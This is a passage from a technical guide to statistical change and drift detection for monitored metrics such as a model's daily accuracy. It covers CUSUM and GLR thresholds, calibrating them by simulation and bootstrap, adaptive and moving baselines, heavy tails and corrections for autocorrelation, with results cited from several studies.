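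A milder form of this problem affects every monitor that estimates its baseline. The one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has an ARL of about 930 if the baseline mean is known. If the operator instead estimates the mean from 90 independent readings, Siegmund's approximation gives an ARL of about 400 when the estimate is one standard error too low and about 2,400 when it is one standard error too high. The average over all possible estimates is about 1,500, which is longer than with a known mean, but about one monitor in six has an ARL below 400.

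In 2008, the journal *Sequential Analysis* published several replies to Mei, all with the same title. One of them, *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* (2008), agreed with Mei. It argued that detection is local and so needs local limits on false alarms, and it demonstrated such limits on a normal mean with an unknown baseline. Another reply gave the view that there are many reasons to use the average run length (ARL), but conceded that Mei's paper "dents this consensus". Chan and Lai offered a Bayesian alternative to Mei's mixtures and discussed the difficulty of computing ARLs in complex systems. Schmid and Knoth (2008) compared several detectors on the expected false alarm rate, a measure Mei had introduced.

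The result of Pollak and Tartakovsky applies when there is a single known baseline, so Mei's objection doesn't contradict it. For an operator who has to estimate the baseline, the false alarm probability over the monitoring period is a better measure. A probability can't exceed 1, so a few monitors with extremely long runs can't dominate its average.

### Calibrating a threshold by simulation

When no formula fits the data, the operator can use simulation to set the threshold. Suppose the baseline period has n readings, the monitoring period will have N, and the operator accepts a probability α of any false alarm during monitoring.

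1. Fit a model without drift to the baseline period, such as an AR(p) model with a suitable noise distribution.
2. Simulate a stream of n + N readings from the fitted model.
3. Re-estimate the mean, the standard deviation and any other parameters the detector uses from the first n simulated readings, exactly as for the real baseline.
4. Run the detector on the other N readings with these estimates, and record the largest value its statistic reaches.
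5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the recorded maxima.

A simulated run gives a false alarm exactly when the maximum of its detection statistic reaches the threshold, so setting the threshold at the 1 − α quantile of these maxima gives a false alarm probability of α under the fitted model. With 2,000 runs and α = 5%, the standard error of that probability is about half a percentage point. AR(p)-FOCuS, a detector for autocorrelated streams, uses this kind of calibration.

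Re-estimation matters because the real detector uses an estimate of the baseline mean. For the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, the false alarm probability over 100 readings is about 10% when the true mean is known, about 13% when the mean is estimated from 90 independent readings, and about 18% when it is estimated from 30. A simulation that skipped step 3 would give 10% in all three cases. It would underestimate the probability by more for positively autocorrelated streams, because their baselines have a smaller effective sample size. But re-estimation can't correct an unrepresentative baseline. If the baseline period was unusually calm, the fitted model will be too calm as well, and the threshold will be too low.

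The threshold also depends on the length of the monitoring period. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, tested detectors that track a classifier's recall and specificity (the shares of positive and negative cases, respectively, that it identifies). With a standard threshold for a single check, 8% to 68% of simulated runs without drift gave a false alarm, depending on how heavily the detector smoothed its estimates. In one configuration, where the standard threshold was 11.83, limiting false alarms to 5% of runs required a threshold of 12.0 for streams of 1,000 observations and 20.8 for streams of 3,000.

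Some detectors keep updating their baseline, so their thresholds have to change too. Ross and colleagues re-estimate a classifier's normal error rate after every observation. Running a new simulation each time would be too slow, so they simulated thresholds for a range of error rates in advance and fitted polynomials to the results. Their published polynomials need checking before use. A longer ARL requires a higher limit, but at an error rate of 10% the polynomials give a limit of 2.15 standard deviations for an ARL of 100 and only 1.91 for an ARL of 1,000.

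All these thresholds are only as good as the null model behind them, whereas e-detectors guarantee a false alarm rate under weaker assumptions.

### What the bootstrap keeps and destroys

Bootstrapping creates null streams from the baseline readings, so the operator doesn't need to choose a distribution. The ordinary bootstrap draws single readings at random with replacement, which preserves skew and other features of the marginal distribution but removes all autocorrelation.

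Chatterjee and Qiu (2009), in *Distribution-Free Cumulative Sum Control Charts Using Bootstrap-Based Control Limits*, show how well resampling can handle skew when readings are independent. Their CUSUM has a series of thresholds, and the one that applies depends on how many readings have passed since the total was last zero. They compared it with a standard CUSUM designed for an ARL of 200, using normal data and two mirror-image skewed distributions.

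| Data | Standard CUSUM | Series of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 202 | 201 |
| Skewed, case II | 670 | 207 |
| Skewed, case III | 120 | 195 |

Case II in the paper has a long upper tail and case III a long lower tail. The results show fewer false alarms for case II, but a long upper tail should cause more of them in a detector of upward shifts, so the labels are probably swapped in the results. Either way, the standard chart's ARL was wrong by a factor of 3.3 in one direction or 1.7 in the other.

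For this comparison, Chatterjee and Qiu first computed the thresholds from the known distributions, then bootstrapped them from 1,000 slightly smoothed baseline readings. With at least 30 separate thresholds, the ARLs ranged from 184 to 207 across the three distributions. Each ARL is an average of only 100 runs, with a standard error of 16 to 29, so the experiment rules out large errors but not moderate ones.

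A short baseline contains little information about extreme values, and resampling can't add any. A reading that occurs once in 1,000 has a 91% chance of being absent from a baseline of 90 readings, in which case the bootstrap will never produce it. If it appears once, the bootstrap will draw it on average once in 90 readings, about 11 times too often. For heavy-tailed metrics, where a single reading can trigger an alarm, the threshold may depend almost entirely on whether the baseline happened to include an extreme value.

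The block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive readings and joins them together, which preserves autocorrelation within each block but not across the joins. For an AR(1) stream with r = 0.8, the true long-run variance is 9 times the ordinary variance. In resampled streams, the ratio is 5.4 with blocks of 10 readings and 7.7 with blocks of 30, compared with 1 for the ordinary bootstrap. But a baseline of 90 readings has only three non-overlapping blocks of 30, so the resampled streams would closely resemble one another. To preserve daily or weekly cycles, blocks also need to be long enough to contain them and start at the same point in the cycle.

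### Thresholds from shuffled data

Shuffling removes autocorrelation, as the ordinary bootstrap does, and experiments by Prati and de Faria show how misleading the resulting thresholds can be. They used two public datasets, one of half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market and one of US flights, labelled by whether each was delayed. They trained a classifier once on each dataset and then left it unchanged. They set the detectors' thresholds so that 5% of shuffled streams would give a false alarm. With the data in its original order, 68% to 99% of streams without an added fault gave an alarm.

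Prati and de Faria also recalibrated the thresholds on native-order streams. This removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all the faults the researchers introduced by scrambling important inputs.

Another attempted fix was to keep the shuffled thresholds but scale down the detector's statistic to allow for autocorrelation. The table shows the results for the main detector.

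| Dataset | False alarms before | False alarms after | Faults detected before | Faults detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 99% | 22–25% | 91–97% | 9–29% |
| Flights | 73–78% | 45–51% | 91–95% | 60–81% |

The detection rates before correction mean little, since a detector that alarms on almost every stream will also alarm on almost every faulty one. Even the corrected results overstate how well the method would work on a live monitor, which has only past data, because the correction used the autocorrelation of the whole dataset after removing a moving average of 1,001 observations. When the researchers instead estimated the autocorrelation from the first 600 observations of each stream, false alarms stayed at 56% to 74% because such a short period misses the long lags.

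Some of these alarms may be correct, because the native-order data contains real changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes and so isn't a true null stream. Prati and de Faria attribute part of the excess to autocorrelation and the rest to real drift. An operator who calibrates on historical logs faces the same difficulty, since those logs may also contain real drift.

### When random alarms improve accuracy

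The Electricity benchmark can make a useless drift detector look good. It has 45,312 records, and the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. Researchers had already used it in more than 40 drift experiments by the time of *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (2013). In that paper, Žliobaitė examined the common practice of judging a detector by the accuracy of a classifier that restarts after each alarm.

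Žliobaitė replaced the detector with random alarms. The classifier ignored the inputs and predicted the most common outcome since the last alarm. Without alarms, it always predicted a fall and was right 58% of the time. Accuracy increased with the frequency of random alarms, up to 85% with an alarm after every record, when the classifier repeated the latest outcome. This works because rises and falls come in long runs. If the outcomes were independent, repeating the last one would be right only 51% of the time.

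Žliobaitė used a standard software package to compare 12 methods with repeating the last outcome, and only two did better. She recommends including this rule in any comparison. For a drift monitor, accuracy after retraining can't replace counting false alarms and measuring detection delays directly.

Counting false alarms requires data in which the times of the changes are known. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, built 11 such datasets from sensor recordings of flying insects. They also warn that a change can be statistically detectable without being important. For example, a sensor may detect a rise in water temperature that is too small to affect the behaviour of the fish under study.

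### Watching many metrics at once

Each additional metric adds false alarms. If 20 independent metrics each have a two-sided CUSUM with an ARL of 465 days, the first false alarm will come after about 23 days on average. To restore an ARL of 465 days for the whole set, each detector needs an ARL 20 times as long. For normal data with k = 0.5, this means raising h by about 3, which adds about six readings to the average delay for a shift of one standard deviation. With a cubic tail, the threshold and the delay both grow by a factor of about 2.7.

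The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm probability by the number of metrics. This keeps the overall probability within the limit however the metrics are related, but it is stricter than necessary when they move together, as token counts and cost do. To account for these relationships, the operator can run simulations that resample the same blocks of time for all metrics, record the largest statistic across them in each run, and calibrate on those maxima. The operator first has to divide each metric's statistic by the threshold that metric would need on its own, or the metric with the heaviest tail will dominate the maxima.

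Monitoring more metrics makes a change in any one of them harder to detect, even with good calibration. In one of Prati and de Faria's simulations, a classifier sorted cases into five classes and a separate detector monitored each class. With the overall false alarm probability fixed at 5%, the detectors caught a change in the rarest class in 48% to 75% of runs, whereas a detector monitoring only that class would have caught it in 80% to 93%. If a drift is likely to affect many metrics at once, setting a threshold on the sum of their CUSUM totals can detect it faster than waiting for one total to reach its own threshold.

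Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms for methods that compare a daily batch of data with a reference set. The data came from a census dataset with 14 features, and the simulations lasted 30 days. Every batch was a random sample from the reference data, so there was no drift and every alarm was false. Singh tested five methods:

- the population stability index (PSI), which compares histograms
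- the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares cumulative distributions
- maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD), which compare several features together
- adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell new data from old

The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30, over five repetitions.

| Batch size | PSI | Adversarial | KS | MMD | LSDD |
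|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The counts stayed low for batches of up to 500. PSI did badly on small batches because its alarm threshold was fixed at 0.2 for every batch size. With ten equally filled bins and no drift, PSI averages about 9 divided by the batch size. For a batch of 50, that average is 0.18, so sampling noise alone nearly reaches the threshold on every feature.

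For KS, MMD and LSDD, the false alarm counts in the tables are identical with and without a Bonferroni correction at every batch size, so they don't show that the correction helped. The KS counts are also surprisingly low for an uncorrected test. A single daily test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and daily tests on 14 independent features should give at least one on about half of the days. The batches were independent random samples, so the experiment doesn't show how autocorrelation affects the false alarm rate.

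### Comparing detectors at the same false alarm rate

Lowering the threshold makes any detector faster, so comparing delays or detection rates is fair only if the false alarm rates match. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (2012) compares the delays of CUSUM, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure and two of its variants at the same ARL.

Detection rates can mislead when detectors have different false alarm rates. In one comparison, Prati and de Faria included a version of DDM, a widely used detector of rising error rates, that watches positive and negative cases separately. At its default settings, it detected 96% of drops in specificity and 79% of drops in recall, while their own detector caught 86% and 53%. But DDM gave false alarms in 21% of runs without drift, compared with 5% for their detector, so the figures don't show which would detect more at the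 same false alarm rate. A low false alarm count can also mislead. In Singh's tests, MMD gave few false alarms but detected almost none of the drifts that Singh introduced.

A fair test calibrates every detector to the same false alarm probability on one set of null streams, then checks that probability on a second set. Prati and de Faria used 200 simulated streams for each step. The second set is needed because a threshold fits the random variation in the streams used to set it. The test then measures detection delays on streams with a known change and counts alarms before the change as false. The null streams need the same tails and autocorrelation as the metric, because detectors with equal false alarm rates on independent normal data can have very different rates on real data.

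## Adapting to an unknown size of change and a moving baseline

A CUSUM needs the metric's mean before the drift (the baseline) and its mean afterwards, but an operator rarely knows either. Researchers call methods that estimate either one "adaptive". Estimating the later mean helps a detector respond faster when the drift has an unexpected size. Updating the baseline prevents false alarms when conditions change harmlessly, but it can also make a real drift look normal.

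### The cost of tuning for the wrong shift

Operators seldom know in advance what kind of change will occur, as Li (2017) points out in *Efficient Global Monitoring Statistics for High-Dimensional Data*. A CUSUM tuned for a shift of δ standard deviations has k = δ/2, so if the true shift is smaller than δ/2, its total tends to fall even after the drift begins. Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021) warn in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* that the method can have almost no power to detect such changes.

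The table shows average delays from Siegmund's approximation for four one-sided detectors. Each has a threshold that gives an ARL of about 930 readings.

| Tuned for a shift of | h | Delay for a shift of 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.9 | 81 | 34 | 15 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 92 | 31 | 12 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 141 | 38 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 247 | 77 | 14 | 3.3 |

In the example with 100 daily tasks, one standard deviation is four percentage points of accuracy. A detector tuned for an eight-point fall takes 247 days to detect a one-point fall, three times as long as a detector tuned for a one-point fall. Tuning for a one-point fall when the actual fall is eight points adds only four days, since detection takes about seven days instead of three.

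The penalty for mistuning grows with the ARL. At an ARL of one million, a detector tuned for a shift of one standard deviation takes about 5,600 readings to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with 300 for a correctly tuned detector. The mistuned detector's delay grows roughly as the square root of the ARL, while the correctly tuned detector's delay grows only as the logarithm of the ARL.

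### Estimating the new level

An operator can run several CUSUMs side by side, each tuned for a different size of shift. An adaptive CUSUM instead keeps a single running total and keeps updating the size it is tuned for. R. S. Sparks proposed the idea in 2000, according to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022). The detector forecasts each reading's mean from earlier readings, usually with an exponentially weighted average, and treats the forecast as the size of the shift.

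Xie, Moustakides and Xie use the plain average of the last w readings. If d_(t−1) is that average just before reading t, the total becomes

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + d_(t−1)·(x_t − d_(t−1)/2)).

This is the ordinary log-likelihood ratio with the estimate in place of δ. In the earlier ten-day example, the four readings before day 9 average 1.06, so the reading of 1.5 on day 9 adds 1.06 × (1.5 − 0.53), or 1.03. The operator sets a minimum for the estimate, equal to the smallest shift worth detecting.

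The estimate has to exclude the current reading. If it were simply x_t, each reading would add x_t²/2, which is never negative, and the total would climb forever without any drift. With an estimate from earlier readings, the likelihood ratio L_t of the new reading has an average of exactly 1 before the change, whatever the estimate happens to be. Xie, Moustakides and Xie use this fact to bound the false alarm rate:

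1. Apply the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, R_t = (1 + R_(t−1))·L_t, starting from zero. Without drift, its expected value rises by exactly 1 per reading.
2. R_t is always at least e^(W_t), because 1 + R is at least as large as the greater of 1 and R.
3. When the total reaches a threshold b, R_t is therefore at least e^b. Its expected value at the alarm can't exceed the expected number of readings so far, so the ARL is at least e^b.

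This is the same bound that holds for an ordinary CUSUM. It requires independent readings and a known distribution before the change.

Errors in the estimate slow detection. For a normal mean, they reduce the average evidence per reading from δ²/2 to δ²/2 − 1/(2w). A window of 10 readings loses a tenth of the evidence for a shift of one standard deviation. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, any window of 16 readings or fewer leaves no positive evidence on average, unless the minimum raises the estimate. But a long window takes longer to fill with readings from after the change. The best compromise is approximately

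w = √(2 log ARL) / δ²,

or about 4, 15 and 59 readings for shifts of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 at an ARL of 1,000.

The best window still depends on the unknown shift. To avoid choosing one, Xie, Moustakides and Xie run every window length from 1 to a maximum M in parallel and stop when any total reaches log(M × ARL). With M = 15, this raises the threshold by 2.7. In their simulations, the parallel version detected the shift almost as fast as the best single window.

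### The generalised likelihood ratio

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) re-estimates the shift separately for every possible change time. Let C_n be the sum of the first n standardised readings. If the drift began just after reading τ and has size δ, the log-likelihood ratio is

δ(C_n − C_τ) − (n − τ)δ²/2.

This is largest when δ equals the average reading since τ. Substituting that average gives

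GLR_n = max over τ of (C_n − C_τ)² / (2(n − τ)).

On day 10 of the example, the maximum comes from a change just after day 4. The six readings since then sum to 7.25, so the statistic is 7.25²/12, or 4.38, and the estimated shift is 1.21. The CUSUM tuned for a shift of 1 reached 4.25 on the same day. The GLR statistic is always at least as large as the CUSUM because it is maximized over the size of the shift as well as the time of the change, so it needs a higher threshold.

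The formula also shows that the GLR is equivalent to testing moving averages of every possible length. A single moving average works well only for some shifts, because a short one misses small shifts and a long one dilutes large shifts with readings from before the change.

A direct calculation checks every earlier change time τ at each new reading, so the computation per reading keeps growing. The usual remedy is to check only recent change times, but the window must be at least as long as the CUSUM's delay, which is about log(ARL)/(δ²/2) readings for a shift of δ standard deviations. For an ARL of 1,000, that is 14 readings for a shift of one standard deviation and 221 for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation.

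Xie, Moustakides and Xie compared this window-limited GLR with their adaptive CUSUM over 1,000 simulated trials per setting, and neither was always faster. For a shift of one standard deviation, the GLR was faster with a window of 30, but a window of 10 made it much slower. For a shift of 0.3, the GLR was clearly slower than the adaptive CUSUM, even with a larger window.

### How FOCuS computes the GLR quickly

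The FOCuS (Functional Online CUSUM) algorithm by Romano and colleagues removes the need for a window. It computes the exact GLR over all past change times, discarding those that can never give the maximum.

The algorithm stores the CUSUM total as a function of the shift size δ:

Q_n(δ) = max(0, Q_(n−1)(δ) + δ(x_n − δ/2)).

For each change time τ, the log-likelihood ratio is a quadratic in δ. Q_n equals the highest of these quadratics at each δ, so it is piecewise quadratic. The procedure below detects upward shifts, and its mirror image detects downward shifts.

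1. Add the new reading to the running sum C_n. For each remaining change time, the algorithm stores only τ, C_τ and the smallest δ at which its curve is the highest. None of these values needs updating.
2. Add a new candidate for a drift that begins after the current reading. Its curve is the zero line.
3. Starting with the most recent of the older candidates, check whether its curve is below zero at its smallest stored δ. If so, delete it and check the next. Stop at the first candidate that passes.
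4. Compute (C_n − C_τ)²/(2(n − τ)) for each remaining candidate, and raise an alarm if the largest value reaches the threshold.

The ten-day example shows why deletion is safe. The standardised readings on days 5 and 6 were 1.25 and 0.5. At the end of day 6, the curve for a drift that began after day 5 is 0.5δ − δ²/2, which is above zero only for δ below 1. The curve for a drift that began after day 4 adds 1.25δ − δ²/2 to this, so it is higher for every δ below 2.5. For every δ, then, either the earlier start or "no drift yet" fits at least as well as a start after day 5. Every later reading adds the same amount to all three curves, so a start after day 5 can never be the best fit and the algorithm deletes it. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) also uses the fact that differences between existing curves don't change, and extends the method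 to other distributions in the exponential family, such as Poisson counts.

Step 3 takes constant time on average because the algorithm adds and deletes each candidate at most once. The time for step 4 depends on how many candidates remain. On a plot of C_t against time, the remaining candidates are corners of the line's lower convex hull, the shape of a string stretched tight beneath it. For independent noise with any continuous distribution, the expected number of candidates for upward shifts after n readings is at most log(n) + 1, which is fewer than 15 for one million readings. Heavy tails therefore don't slow the algorithm, but they do affect its false alarm rate. Romano and colleagues report processing one million readings in under a second on an ordinary computer.

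They also compared FOCuS with sets of 10 and 20 CUSUMs, with all thresholds set for an ARL of one million. The set of 10 detected shifts slightly faster when the true shift matched one of its settings, because it had a lower threshold. FOCuS was faster for other shifts, sometimes substantially. With 20 CUSUMs, the differences were small except for shifts outside the range the set covered. An operator with one reading a day can compute the GLR directly or use a set of CUSUMs. FOCuS is more useful for metrics recorded on every request, such as latency. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) extends it to autocorrelated streams.

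### Learning the baseline during monitoring

One version of FOCuS also estimates the mean before the change. For every possible change time, it compares the average before that time with the average after it. Romano and colleagues tested it on 100 simulated streams, one of which shifted after 200 readings. They compared it with *ocd*, which uses fixed baselines, at an ARL of 5,000.

| Shift in one stream | *ocd*, means known | *ocd*, means from 500 readings | FOCuS, means known | FOCuS, means unknown |
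|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 318 | 1,281 | 365 | 1,446 |
| 1 | 36 | 131 | 25 | 27 |

For the larger shift, learning the baseline during monitoring barely slowed FOCuS, while estimating it once from 500 readings made *ocd* much slower. For the smaller shift, both methods took about four times as long to detect it as they did with known means.

Small shifts are hard to detect with an unknown baseline because the expected evidence for a change has an upper limit, whereas with a known baseline it keeps growing. If a shift of δ standard deviations occurs after τ readings, the expected evidence approaches τδ²/2 as monitoring continues. With 90 readings before the change and an alarm threshold of 8, a shift smaller than about 0.42 standard deviations would trigger an alarm only if random noise pushed the evidence over the threshold.

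The Page–Hinkley test is a simpler detector with a moving baseline. It is a CUSUM that subtracts the running average of all readings since its last restart:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − x̄_t − k).

After a drift, new readings gradually pull the baseline x̄_t towards the new level. Suppose the mean rises by one standard deviation 20 readings after a restart and k = 0.5. On average, the total gains about 3.6 over the next 20 readings and then starts to fall. With a threshold of 5, the detector could easily miss the drift. If the same drift began 200 readings after the restart, the detector would raise an alarm long before the baseline caught up.

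EWMA charts can have a fixed or a moving baseline. For a classifier with a normal error rate p0, *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the alarm rule z_t > p0 + Lσ_t, where z_t is the weighted average of recent errors and σ_t is its standard deviation. After many tasks, σ_t settles at √(p0(1 − p0)λ/(2 − λ)). With p0 = 20%, L = 3 and the commonly suggested λ = 0.2, the alarm level is 60%, which suits only large changes. With λ = 0.001, the alarm level is 22.7%, and the average would cross it about 1,100 tasks after the error rate rises to 24%. The method of Ross and colleagues keeps re-estimating p0, so a slow rise in errors also raises the alarm level.

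ADWIN (adaptive windowing) adjusts how much past data it keeps. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to spare users from choosing a time scale for change. It lets its window grow while the data look stable. After each reading, it considers ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and if their averages differ too much, it reports a change and drops the oldest data. For readings between 0 and 1, the required difference is

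ε = √( log(4n/α) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n0 + 1/n1.

Here n0 and n1 are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total and α limits the false alarm probability at each step. The formula assumes independence but nothing about the shape of the distribution.

This generality makes ADWIN slow to detect small changes. If a model's failure rate rises from 20% to 24% and α = 5%, the difference reaches ε only when the window has about 8,850 tasks on each side of the change. At 100 tasks a day, that takes 89 days, compared with about 10 for the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The CUSUM has the advantage of being given the baseline and the approximate size of the shift. The two delays also don't correspond to equal false alarm rates, because ADWIN's actual rate is usually far below its limit.

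### How a moving baseline absorbs a slow decline

Suppose the accuracy of the model with 100 daily tasks falls by one percentage point every 30 days, from 80% to about 68% after a year. The standard deviation of a daily score is about four points, so the mean falls by 0.0083 standard deviations a day. The operator runs a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 8 to detect falls in accuracy. It would give a false alarm about once in 52 years if the baseline were known and constant.

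If the baseline is the average of the previous 30 days, it lags the current level by 15.5 days. The gap between them stays at 0.13 standard deviations, or half a point. Because the gap is smaller than k, the total falls by 0.37 a day on average and keeps returning to zero. Siegmund's approximation gives this monitor about a one in nine chance of an alarm from random noise during the year, so most such monitors would raise no alarm while the model lost 12 points.

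A lagged baseline leaves a gap between the baseline period and the present. The one in the table uses 30 days of readings that end 60 days before the current reading. The table compares it with the other two baselines, ignoring noise and the small change in the standard deviation.

| Baseline | Gap after 90 days of decline | Day of alarm | Accuracy at alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 80% | 0.75 and growing | 104 | 76.5% |
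| Lagged | 0.63 | 132 | 75.6% |
| Previous 30 days | 0.13 | None | – |

A lagged baseline works only if the daily decline times the lag in days exceeds k. If accuracy fell half as fast, the gap would settle at 0.31 and the lagged monitor would miss the decline too. A fixed baseline would still catch it, but later.

Moving baselines handle sudden shifts better, but the window has to be long enough. After a shift of one standard deviation, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and a baseline of the previous m readings rises by at most about m/8 on average before the baseline catches up. With a 30-day baseline, the rise is less than 4, so this monitor would often miss a sudden four-point fall as well.

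Fixed baselines, by contrast, raise false alarms when the metric has a harmless trend. The year-long fall in output length that Nixon and colleagues recorded, for example, would have kept triggering alarms. A fixed baseline is the better choice for a benchmark with the same questions every day, because usage can't change the difficulty. For traffic metrics, an operator can use an updating baseline to detect sudden changes and a separate comparison with a fixed reference period to detect slow ones. A person then has to decide whether a slow trend is harmless.

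### What extreme values do to adaptive detectors

Heavy tails cause more false alarms in the GLR than in an ordinary CUSUM. A reading 60 standard deviations above the baseline adds 59.5 to a CUSUM tuned for a shift of 1. In the GLR it counts for 60²/2, or 1,800, because the best fit is a shift of 60 standard deviations that began with that reading. With a threshold of 12.5, the GLR raises an alarm for any single reading at least five standard deviations from the baseline. About one in 1.7 million readings is that extreme with normal data, compared with one in 309 with the cubic-tailed distribution used earlier.

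Lengthening the ARL also increases detection delay more for the GLR than for an ordinary CUSUM. With a cubic tail, making the ARL a thousand times as long multiplies the CUSUM's threshold and delay by ten. It multiplies the GLR's by a hundred because the GLR statistic squares each reading. FOCuS computes the same statistic, so it has the same weakness.

An adaptive CUSUM gives the extreme reading less weight, because its estimate comes from earlier readings. With an estimate of 0.5, the reading of 60 adds about 30, which is still enough for a false alarm. The reading then enters the running estimate and, with a window of 10, raises it by 6 for the next 10 readings. During that time, a reading at the baseline adds 6 × (0 − 3), or −18. Even during a real drift of one standard deviation, the total stays at zero until the extreme reading leaves the window.

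Extreme values also distort the baseline. One reading of 60 among 30 raises their average by 2 and their standard deviation from 1 to 11. If the mean then rises by three of the original standard deviations, the standardised shift is only (3 − 2)/11, or 0.09. That is far below k = 0.5, so one extreme value can hide the next change. The damage depends on the type of baseline:

- **Fixed:** One such reading among 90 raises the standard deviation to 6.4. The same drift then standardises to 0.36, and the CUSUM total tends to fall for as long as the operator keeps the baseline.
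- **Updating:** The problem ends when the reading leaves the window, but it returns with every new extreme value.
- **Lagged:** The reading does the same damage as in an updating baseline, but only after the gap has passed. The operator has that time to find and remove it.

ADWIN avoids estimating a standard deviation in the formula above, but it needs a known range for the readings. With 1,000 older readings, 300 newer ones and α = 5%, the averages have to differ by 16% of the range to trigger an alarm. If replies are limited to 32,000 tokens and their lengths have a standard deviation of 440 tokens, the average length has to change by about 5,100 tokens, or 11.5 standard deviations.

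Romano and colleagues also built a version of FOCuS that caps how much a single reading can count against a proposed mean. They compared it with a neural-network detector called Numenta HTM on processor usage from Amazon servers, where isolated spikes are common. The capped version gave 7 false detections, compared with 13 for the neural network, and missed a similar number of anomalies. The neural network generally detected anomalies slightly faster.

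## Correcting for autocorrelation

An operator can correct for autocorrelation by raising the threshold, averaging readings in batches, monitoring the prediction errors of a time-series model, or deriving a new detector from that model. Each method assumes more about the stream than the one before. We can compare their detection delays on an AR(1) stream with r = 0.8 whose mean rises by one standard deviation of the readings. All the detectors are one-sided and have an ARL of about 930. If the readings were independent, a CUSUM would detect this shift in about 10 readings on average.

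### Raising the threshold

The simplest correction is to keep the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and use the long-run variance v to set a higher threshold. At r = 0.8, v is 9. Siegmund's approximation then gives a threshold between 23 and 35, depending on the step correction, and an average delay of about 55 readings.

Most of that delay is unavoidable. The sum of n autocorrelated readings has a variance of about nv, so each reading provides evidence of δ²/(2v) for a lasting shift of δ standard deviations, compared with δ²/2 for an independent reading. At r = 0.8, an autocorrelated reading provides a ninth as much evidence. The delay grows by less than a factor of nine, however, because an autocorrelated stream also has fewer separate opportunities for a false alarm.

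A high threshold causes more unnecessary delay when the shift is large. If the mean rises by three standard deviations, the total climbs by 2.5 per reading and takes roughly 10 to 14 readings to reach the threshold. A detector that models the autocorrelation can catch the same shift from a single reading.

### Estimating the long-run variance

The new threshold is only as accurate as the estimate of v. Analysts estimate v by adding up the autocovariances of the baseline readings, giving longer lags less weight. Without the weights, the sum over all lags would be exactly zero for any data, because deviations from the sample mean add up to zero. The bandwidth determines how quickly the weights fall. A small bandwidth leaves out real correlations, while a large one adds noise.

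*A likelihood ratio approach to sequential change point detection* (Dette and Gösmann, 2018) shows how much this matters for short baselines. Its detector compares the averages before and after each possible change time, and is designed to give a false alarm in 5% of streams. Dette and Gösmann ran it on 5,000 simulated streams per setting, with a monitoring period as long as the baseline. The table shows the actual false alarm probabilities.

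| Stream | Baseline | Long-run variance estimated | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50 | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| AR(1), r = 0.1 | 50 | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| AR(1), r = 0.3 | 50 | 14.2% | 7.0% |
| AR(1), r = 0.3 | 100 | 11.8% | 6.6% |

The bandwidth was the base-10 logarithm of the baseline length, or 1.7 for 50 readings. At r = 0.3, the true value of v is 1.86, but the formula with that bandwidth would give 1.35 even if the autocovariances were known exactly. Only the streams with r = 0.3 had skewed noise, so autocorrelation may not explain all the extra false alarms.

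Self-normalisation avoids estimating v by dividing the detector's statistic by another quantity that grows with v, so that v cancels out. In *Ordinal Patterns Based Change Points Detection* (2025), for example, the divisor comes from the running sums within the stretches before and after a possible change. However, Dette and Gösmann found that self-normalised detectors missed substantially more changes.

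Choosing the bandwidth from data that contain a shift inflates the estimate of v, because the shift looks like strong autocorrelation. A larger shift can therefore be harder to detect than a smaller one, as *Segmenting Time Series via Self-Normalization* (2021) also describes. An online monitor avoids this problem by estimating v from the baseline period alone, provided that the baseline contains no shift.

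Two retrospective methods offer some protection when the data used to estimate v might contain a shift. *Change Point Analysis with Irregular Signals* (Kley, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looks for upward shifts. It divides the data into batches, assumes that the batch with the lowest average came before any shift, and estimates v only from data up to the end of that batch. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026) combines each reading with three earlier, widely spaced ones, using weights that add up to zero, so a constant level cancels out and a shift affects only the combinations that span it.

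Kley and colleagues estimate v by multiplying the variance of overlapping batch averages by the batch length. Short batches miss the longer correlations, as short blocks do in the bootstrap. At r = 0.8, a threshold based on batches of 10 readings would give an ARL of roughly 200 instead of 930.

Fitting an AR(1) model and calculating v from r doesn't require choosing a bandwidth, but small errors in r become large errors in v. With 90 baseline readings and a true r of 0.8, the estimate of r typically falls between 0.70 and 0.82, so the estimate of v falls between about 6 and 10.

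### Averaging in batches

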